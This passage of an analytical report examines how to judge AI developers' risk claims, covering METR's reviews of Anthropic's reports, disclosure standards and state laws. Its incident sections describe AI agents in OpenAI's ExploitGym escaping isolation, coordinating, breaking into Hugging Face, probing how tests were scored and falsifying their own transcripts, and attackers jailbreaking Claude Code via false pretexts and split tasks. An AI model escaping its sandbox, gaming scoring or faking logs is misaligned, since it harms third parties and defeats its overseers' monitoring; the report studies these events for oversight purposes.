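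Anthropic had attributed four redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. Overall, METR judged that the redacted text would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. This judgment is useful because readers have no other way to find out whether a redaction hides something important.

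METR also asked more than two dozen questions, and the answers sometimes changed its view in unexpected ways. For example, Anthropic had reported a worrying score for Opus 4.6 on a test of whether it could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

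METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found several of the supporting arguments weak. It was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what Anthropic changed in response to criticism.

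The May 2026 review was much more critical. It concerned a section of a separate document, Anthropic's general risk report from February. Anthropic argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

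METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the probability was 40%, they would all have chosen this answer, and the survey would have looked unanimous even though 40% is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

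Five of the 16 had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic sent these five follow-up messages and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published statement was inaccurate. METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input in deciding whether the model required the next safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

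METR also had a more basic objection to the argument. AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people only chose the overall direction. A survey about replacing researchers could miss this speedup.

METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence there. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research.

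METR (2026) published this review alongside an updated version, which assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer and describe the improvements as "modest". In the updated version, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it kept its main verdict because an accurate count of the answers does not narrow a range of 0% to 50%.

### Whether the public can rely on such reviews

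The developers had different powers over each of these publications:

| Publication | Developer's power over it | Resulting changes, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Review before publication | Redacted checklist details, reasoning extracts and some context |
| Sabotage review (March 2026) | Redaction and veto | Reworded one minor objection |
| Automated research review (May 2026) | Redaction and veto | None |
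| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Redaction of non-public facts and silent exit | Removed some supporting details |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Review and approval | None to conclusions or tone |

These reports still deserve some weight despite METR's warning about "robust formal oversight". In May, METR said publicly that Anthropic had not made its case, and Anthropic allowed this although it could have vetoed the review. The criticism included facts that only someone with private access could have known, such as the missing answer. This is good evidence that METR is willing to criticise a developer and that Anthropic was willing to tolerate it.

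A veto also does less damage if the public knows a review is under way. Anthropic let METR talk openly about both 2026 reviews throughout, so people would have noticed if either had not been published. The silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report is worse in this respect, even though the companies had no veto over the report.

However, METR's evaluations and reviews of individual models all ended in agreement that the risk in question was low. Readers have not yet seen what happens when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees. A developer would have the strongest reason to use its veto then, so the cases so far don't show how well the arrangement would work in such a dispute.

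METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, which removes one conflict of interest. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its work. METR would struggle to do this work without access, which a developer can refuse next time without giving a reason.

How much an outside review should reassure readers also depends on the claim. METR read the redacted passages in the sabotage report, so its opinion that they don't matter much deserves considerable weight. METR did not verify OpenAI's answers to the checklist, so the answers remain OpenAI's claims, even in a report with METR's name on it. The AAIMES Network wants evaluators to disclose enough for others to replicate their work where feasible, but only another assessor with similar access could repeat most of what METR did.

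Developers could make these reviews more trustworthy without revealing anything hazardous by announcing each assessment when it starts, publishing their assurances word for word, and giving up the right to block conclusions. METR wants to limit developers' control to redactions in future, and SecureBio's rules already bar developers from removing unfavourable findings. OpenAI accepted a public report without a right of approval in May, but had that right again for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

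Unless the law requires an audit, a developer can also choose to have no outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review of the company's risk reports. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and argues that it should at least request one for the next report.

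## Attack and incident reports based on company records

Testers choose an evaluation's target and its defenses. The target of a real attack has not been simplified for a test, so a single confirmed break-in is strong evidence that a model can break into systems outside a laboratory, but weak evidence of how often models do so, because failed attempts and unnoticed intrusions are rarely counted.

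The developer usually holds the most detailed records of an attack that uses its model. Most closed models run on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and the logs there contain the user's instructions, the model's written reasoning and its actions. The victim sees only what reached its own network and often can't tell whether a person, a script or a model sent it. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, they have the only full log. Public reports therefore overrepresent closed models from companies that look for misuse and choose to publish what they find.

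### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms running defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. They targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

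Anthropic's main claim is that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, but Anthropic does not say what the percentage measures. In one of its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The operators' share of the time was therefore between 1% and 14%. The 80–90% figure roughly describes who did the labour, but the operators had a much larger share of the important decisions, since they picked the targets and approved the break-ins, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take.

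Anthropic based the estimate on the volume and pattern of activity and on its pace, which peaked at several operations per second. Nobody could have typed each request that fast, but an ordinary script can match that pace, so it doesn't show how much judgement Claude exercised. The transcripts could show this, but Anthropic has not published them with the report.

Anthropic cautioned that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. It also acknowledged that it sees only how people use Claude. It still wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", which one company's logs cannot establish.

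Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are the network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that defenders look for in their logs. The report describes the attackers' tools only by type, names no victims and does not explain how Anthropic identified the group. Anthropic could reply that the group mostly used common open-source tools, whose fingerprints would also appear on many systems that had not been attacked, and that it had shared information privately with authorities and affected organisations. This is a reasonable defence for withholding the tools' fingerprints but not the network addresses, which other companies could have used to check whether they were among the 30 targets.

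Good corroboration would come from a victim or government agency that had found the same intrusion in its own records, not from sources that merely repeat the report. The malware catalogue Malpedia, for example, has an entry for the report, but it credits only Anthropic. The core of the story is still credible, partly because Anthropic had to admit that attackers had talked its model into helping them, but the percentage is much less trustworthy.

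### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The second case is much better documented. In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, on tens of thousands of agents (separate running copies of a model). OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Many found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service and got online. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

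Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response, and its investigation had found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside storage account. This match between the two companies' separate records is the best evidence of who was responsible, and Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 contains no comparable match.

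Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published a 91-page joint account. The joint account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Its own systems and alerts, past training and test runs, details from Hugging Face | 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, all supplied by OpenAI |
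| Period | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all transcripts from 7 July or later |
| Agents' main aim | Finding solutions to the test | Finding out how the test was scored |
| Main limit | A company investigating itself | Six days on site, no direct access to OpenAI's systems or to the main model |

The two best-known figures, about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, come from the joint report. Greenblatt (2026) repeated the first figure in a summary for Redwood the next day, which does not independently confirm it. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the transcripts to get the second figure, which includes agents that had only done preparatory work, such as searching for exposed credentials.

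The 700 agents that took part in the coordinated attack were 58% of the agents on the board, but at most 7% of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 10,000. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for several hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. None of these percentages is a general rate at which agents attack companies. The agents read each other's messages and copied each other, so for estimating that rate, the 700 are closer to one observation than to 700 separate ones.

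### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI states as fact that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by wanting to understand how the scoring worked. Hugging Face had reached a view close to OpenAI's from its own records. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

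The investigators relied on AI tools' labels for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools labeled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, they labeled about 60 agents with the scoring program and about 30 with solutions or earlier attempts. The Wilson intervals are 50% to 69% and 22% to 40%, so sampling error alone does not explain the difference. But the intervals don't account for wrong labels. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely and found the two motives hard to tell apart. "Seemed" is therefore the better wording, and the two reports disagree less than their summaries suggest.

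Another weakness of the labels is that the investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it summarised an agent's description of malicious code without making clear that the description was deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

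OpenAI also called the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. One cause was that some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The combination may well be rare, but OpenAI also reports that agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May and probed their surroundings more and more during training. The term "outlier" therefore fits the break-in better than the behaviour that led to it. The outside investigators couldn't test OpenAI's claim because their agreement with the company excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

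### What a second reading of the same records can add

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first gave Wijk and colleagues about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had selected them all by searching for signs of the intrusion. During a second visit, Wijk and colleagues tested how complete this set was by looking in it for the agents that wrote 15 messages about the attack, and found three of those agents. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

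For a third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, which gives a Wilson interval of 95% to nearly 100%. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they had only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by making a command appear to return something it hadn't. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small and obvious tests, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the investigators had published after the second visit, they would have left out one of the most important facts about their evidence.

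This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, published the same day. OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Perhaps it meant that the logs faithfully recorded what each agent received, including the fake output. OpenAI had reviewed drafts of the joint report and could have briefly explained the difference. Comparing two accounts of the same records is useful because it exposes disagreements like this one.

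A second reading can't recover what the records never contained. The formula for several independent reviewers therefore needs one more quantity, the probability $c$ that an event left a trace in the records at all. If each of $k$ teams notices a trace with probability $q$, they all miss the event with probability

$$(1-c)+c(1-q)^k$$

With $c$ at 90% and $q$ at 50%, one team misses the event 55% of the time, and three teams all miss it 21% of the time. Even a thousand teams would all miss it 10% of the time.

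The missing records might also be the ones that matter most. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. Hugging Face's logs are a useful check on OpenAI's records because OpenAI's agents had no obvious way to edit both companies' records consistently.

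OpenAI also redacted some of what the investigators did see, including some figures on the scale of the experiments and details of how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR and Redwood stated that no unmarked redaction was important to their conclusions. METR had given the same assurance in earlier work under similar terms.

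The agreed scope probably kept more information from readers than the redactions did. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. METR had proposed that investigations of such incidents cover root causes. The Decoder reports that investigating these could take weeks or months.

Some of OpenAI's statements also need careful reading. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists the company's dated updates, including one saying that Astra was not involved, and rightly argues that open corrections are a good sign. However, the August report adds that on 19 July a different model from Astra's family regained administrator access to the software service inside OpenAI. Astra itself was not involved, but the shorter statement might have reassured readers more than the facts justified.

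### Incidents compared with test results

A test result is more reliable than an incident report in one sense, because testers can repeat the test under the same conditions and count the failures. Anyone with the model and the set-up can rerun ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but nobody can rerun the attack on Hugging Face, which has since shut the agents out.

The incident is a better measure of the ability itself than UK AISI's simulated networks, because the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with its own security staff. But the agents worked in a large group that shared discoveries, had very large computing budgets and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. The incident does not show that one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, as customers use it, could do the same.

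A developer can turn an incident into a test to find out how often the behaviour occurs. OpenAI did this after July and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's products. This is encouraging, but readers also need the starting rate, as they do with uplift ratios. A 100-fold fall from 10% of runs would still leave about 1,000 cases in a million runs.

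### How far one event should move an estimate

If an attack is confirmed, the ability to carry it out exists, so nearly all the remaining doubt should be about whether the report is accurate. Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance that AI agents could break into a real company, and now thinks the accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion are 95% likely to be broadly right. The new estimate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 96%. If the same reader had only the GTG-1002 report and thought it 70% likely to be broadly right, the estimate would be 76%.

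For frequency, the right change depends on the reasons behind the earlier estimate. Imagine three forecasters who each put the chance of such an intrusion in the coming year at about 9%. The first two think of it as a rate. If a forecaster's evidence is worth $k$ events in $t$ years, a standard model gives the chance of at least one event in the next year as

$$1-\left(\frac{t}{t+1}\right)^k$$

The first forecaster's evidence is equivalent to one event in ten years, and the second's is equivalent to ten events in 100 years. An intrusion then happens within the year. The first forecaster has two events in 11 years and should raise their forecast from 9% to 16%. The second has 11 events in 101 years and should raise theirs only to 10%.

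The third forecaster reached 9% differently, by combining a 20% chance that models were capable of such an attack with a 45% chance of one in any year if they were. The intrusion shows that they are capable, so this forecaster's estimate should rise to at least 45%. Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" while writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence. That is a fair description for anyone who had doubted that models were capable of such an attack.

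All three estimates would also need to be raised to account for better models and lowered to account for the safeguards OpenAI has added since July. If a developer had published only "very unlikely" before the incident, readers could not tell whether its new estimate should be 10% or 45%. Developers should therefore publish the reasons for an estimate with the number before an incident occurs, and in particular whether they expect safety because the model is incapable or because the circumstances are rare.

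## Rules for what is published, redacted and sent to regulators

Developers largely decide how much of the reasoning behind an estimate to publish, but voluntary standards and a few laws now set some rules. Most of these rules cover which documents to publish, what to remove from them and who gets the full version, and very few address how sure a developer is of its conclusions.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

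Biology has the most detailed guidance on what to keep private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reflects the early thinking of the industry body's member companies. It sorts the contents of an evaluation by who should see them:

| Tier | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field of biology, type of test, participants' expertise, models tested, harmless example tasks, method of analysis, main results, limitations |
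| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation methods |
| 3 | The developer and others who need the information to reduce the risk | Specific weaknesses an attacker could exploit, training data, private test sets |

By default, a developer should share information more widely only if it is highly confident that this won't help attackers or draw their attention to a new idea. It can share a specific weakness after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

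Eight of the Forum's 18 entries can change tier depending on the result. A developer would normally name the model it tested, for example, but not if the test revealed a weakness that could greatly increase the risk. An attacker who knows this rule could infer from a missing name that the model has such a weakness. A developer can avoid this by withholding the same information whatever the result, as Anthropic does with its nuclear tests.

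The Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. They have a good argument, because a model's failure on a test means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability. However, the Forum puts elicitation methods in Tier 2, since its experts could not agree on making them public. It suggests that developers could at least publish the hours they spent and their general approach.

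The Forum also reserves the detailed interpretation of results for trusted networks. A company could follow the tiers, publish a score and a risk level, and never explain why that score implies that risk. This restriction is too cautious, because the threshold score that would have worried the developer usually couldn't help an attacker, even though a full attack scenario could. Anthropic published most of its thresholds for Claude Opus 4.

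### STREAM and what it requires when questions are secret

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, started from what an outside reader needs to know. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and wrote 28 criteria in six categories:

- Threat relevance: which capability and which attacker the test concerns, what scores would be strong evidence either way, and an example question.
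- Test construction and grading: the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how the graders worked.
- Elicitation: the version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
- Model performance: average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline performance: how people did on the same test, or another point of comparison.
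- Interpretation: the conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts for the coming months, how long staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements.

STREAM covers reports on question sets and similar benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, not uplift trials or expert probing. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting all of them. The score deliberately measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a terrible test, because a clear description lets readers see the test's flaws.

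A developer that keeps its questions secret must still publish how many there are, what form the answers take, and who wrote the answer key and what qualifications they have. It must also publish at least one question with a sample answer, but it can redact major parts of both as long as readers can still tell how complex the task is. In one invented example, McCaslin and colleagues remove a pathogen's name and four steps of a procedure, but note that the steps ran to about 600 words and that the question was slightly harder than the median.

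If even this would reveal too much, the developer gives the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The statement's value depends on what the third party did. "We received the prompts" is nearly useless, while "we ran the prompts and could not improve the score in two weeks" addresses the doubt most readers will have.

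STREAM also requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full marks, they must also state whether they recorded this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI evaluations in general, suggests another way to record it, with a hash of the private plan, like the hashes Anthropic publishes for software flaws. The format also includes a question, absent from STREAM, about whether evaluators tested earlier versions of the model and left those results out.

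STREAM's criteria for uncertainty and interpretation do not call for a probability that the conclusion is right. A developer can satisfy them by reporting an interval for the score and a label such as "medium risk".

### How three reports measured up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted 23 criteria rather than the full 28, presumably because the 28 never all apply at once, since a test normally has either human or automated graders, and either a human baseline or none.

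Taken together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight in full. No report met the other seven even partly. The reporting on any single test met a smaller share. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only eight of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most five of 19. The companies could therefore improve a good deal just by adopting each other's reporting practices.

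The seven unmet criteria include some of the most important. No developer printed an example question, fully described how it elicited the model's capabilities, or stated what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or plan a project.

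The comparison also shows how a missing detail can change what a score means. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one right answer. SecureBio later tested both models in its harder format, where the model has to find every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. OpenAI did say which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, so OpenAI was not hiding a bad result.

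Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that one of these comparisons favors the model, because the virologists took the test in a harder format than the model did.

These counts need some caution because Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped to write STREAM, and they admit that other people could grade the same reports differently. They let the companies' safety teams object before they settled the grades. They also chose three of the more detailed reports available, all from before STREAM existed, so the results probably overstate the quality of the industry's reporting in spring 2025 and are a poor guide to its reporting now.

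Assessments of newer reports tend to be broader. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives companies letter grades in areas including risk assessment and information sharing. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines a set of system cards, including Meta's report on its 2026 model Muse Spark. He argues that when readers can't follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, they are left with "a summary of institutional judgement".

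Some 2026 reports would do better on particular STREAM criteria. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, for example, shows which tests its classifications depend on. Anthropic's inaccurate account of its staff survey in February shows why the criterion on disagreements matters.

### Government guidance

The AAIMES Network's guidance on what evaluators should share, which the Canadian government published, has the opposite default from the Forum's. Evaluators should "maximize transparency" and then decide deliberately what to withhold. They should state:

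- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent
- the method, including how far people checked any automated grading
- the version of the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any relationship with the developer that could create a conflict of interest.

If a data set is too hazardous to release, evaluators should explain how they made and validated it, and possibly add harmless synthetic examples. The network also lets trusted bodies and developers see more than the public. Under either default, nobody should publish a list of weapons questions. The defaults differ on harmless material that a developer would rather not discuss, such as its reasons for choosing a threshold. Under the network's default, the developer needs a reason to withhold such material.

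The conflict-of-interest rule is easy for an outside assessor to follow, but it is less clear what a company that tests its own model should disclose, since that conflict is already obvious. The company could still disclose useful details, such as whether the staff who judged the evidence own company shares.

In the United States, CAISI drafted NIST AI 800-2, a more technical document on automated benchmark tests of language models. CAISI took comments on a first draft until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the document's practices are voluntary. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes a companion document, AI 800-3, which covers the statistics of such tests.

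This guidance is most detailed for automated tests, where uncertainty is easiest to report because the questions can be counted and a formula gives the interval. The hardest judgements about weapons depend on uplift trials and expert opinion. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), also produced by the same network, excludes uplift studies from its scope.

### What the laws require

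Three US states have such a law, but as of December 2026 only California's has taken effect. New York's and Illinois's start on 1 January 2027. The federal government could still oppose all three. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York's governor first signed her state's law, according to the National Law Review.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The law's text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means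 a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require the developer to send that text to anyone.

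Nobody has to check the justifications either, and a developer can choose the wrong one. METR thinks Anthropic did so for one passage of its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, by default every three months. That may be too slow, because a company could start using a model internally and announce it publicly between two summaries. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

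SB 53 comes closest to regulating stated confidence in its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If a company's staff think there is a 60% chance that a model is dangerous and the company publishes "unlikely (20–45%)", it has probably broken the law. If it publishes "we cannot rule out that the model is dangerous", it has said nothing false. A cautious lawyer will prefer the second statement, even though the good-faith exemption should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

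Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the regulator sees much more than the public. Companies that sign the Code send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, without redactions unless a national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most, and the company can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards. In the full report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is similar to STREAM's question about what would change the conclusion, except that the answer goes to the AI Office. The Office can question the report and evaluate a model itself, but it doesn't have to check the company's stated confidence.

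Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act that required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to two state bodies and hire an independent auditor every year. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and signed amendments on 27 March 2026.

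Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended act requires the same risk frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. The act no longer includes the audit, and its rules on redaction are probably close to California's. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules, so it might still ask developers for more detail about their evidence.

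Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, requires large developers to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that has to hire an auditor, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

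The law firm Akerman sees the audit as the missing step in the other states' laws, because neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. But if a company's framework commits it to comparing its models with a threshold and publishing the outcome, the auditor checks only that it did so, not whether "below threshold" was the right conclusion or how sure the company should have been. A company that committed to publishing a likelihood and the reasons for it would give the auditor more to check, but would also have more ways to break the law, so the audit gives companies a slight incentive to promise less.

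| Rules | Who gets the unredacted report | What a redaction needs | Must anyone check the stated confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | For the Office, a national security law; for the public, a commercial or security reason | No, though the AI Office may |
| California SB 53 | Nobody; the developer keeps it for five years | One of the permitted grounds, with a description and justification | No |
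| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | No, unless the new office adds a rule |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Probably the auditor, where the audit needs it | Probably as in California | No; the auditor checks compliance |

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. On paper, this goes further than California's SB 53, which does not require an auditor. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would risk only its reputation. From 2028, Illinois law will require companies to have an auditor.

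### Rewriting "below threshold"

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "The model remains below our threshold for biological weapons uplift." The developer of this invented model could replace it with the following:

> It is very unlikely (5–20%) that this model could give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. The model answered 52% of 200 questions about laboratory problems correctly (95% interval: 45–59%). Before testing, we decided that we could not call the model below threshold if it scored 60% or more. We tested three versions and report the highest score. Four of five outside experts agreed with our conclusion, and the fifth thought the risk was higher. We did not run a laboratory trial. We have withheld 199 of the questions and the full threat scenario because they contain hazardous details, and our prompts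 because they are trade secrets. A government AI institute has read everything we withheld but has not repeated our tests. In its statement below, the institute explains why it thinks the omissions do not affect our conclusion.

A real developer would name the institute. The first two paragraphs keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as ICD 203 requires of US intelligence analysts. The 5–20% is a judgement, but a simple calculation can check whether it is reasonable. In the earlier illustrative example of Bayes' rule, a reader who started at 30% and had some doubts about the elicitation ended up at 16% after a favourable result, which is within that range.

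The 45–59% interval ends just below 60%, and weak prompts could easily have lowered the model's score by more than one percentage point, so the institute's opinion of the prompts matters more than the interval. The institute also has to say whether the missing material affects the conclusion. SecureBio already does this in its own reports, under rules that build on the AEF-1 standard.

A developer that followed STREAM would already publish most of the second paragraph and the institute's statement. California would require it to summarise its results and the role of outside evaluators, and to justify what it withheld, but none of these rules would make it publish the 5–20% range.

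The developer's communications staff would probably, and understandably, object to publishing the 20% figure, because a journalist could report it as "up to a one-in-five chance of helping terrorists". But the original sentence is compatible with the same risk and doesn't disclose it. If the developer finds 20% too high to publish, it should run the laboratory trial or add safeguards before release.

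Readers can also use the figure to judge the developer over time. If the developer published 20 such estimates averaging 10%, about two of the 20 models should turn out to be dangerous. If later trials showed that eight were, readers would know to distrust the next estimate. They could not learn this if the developer had only reported "below threshold" 20 times, because it would never have stated how often it expected to be wrong.
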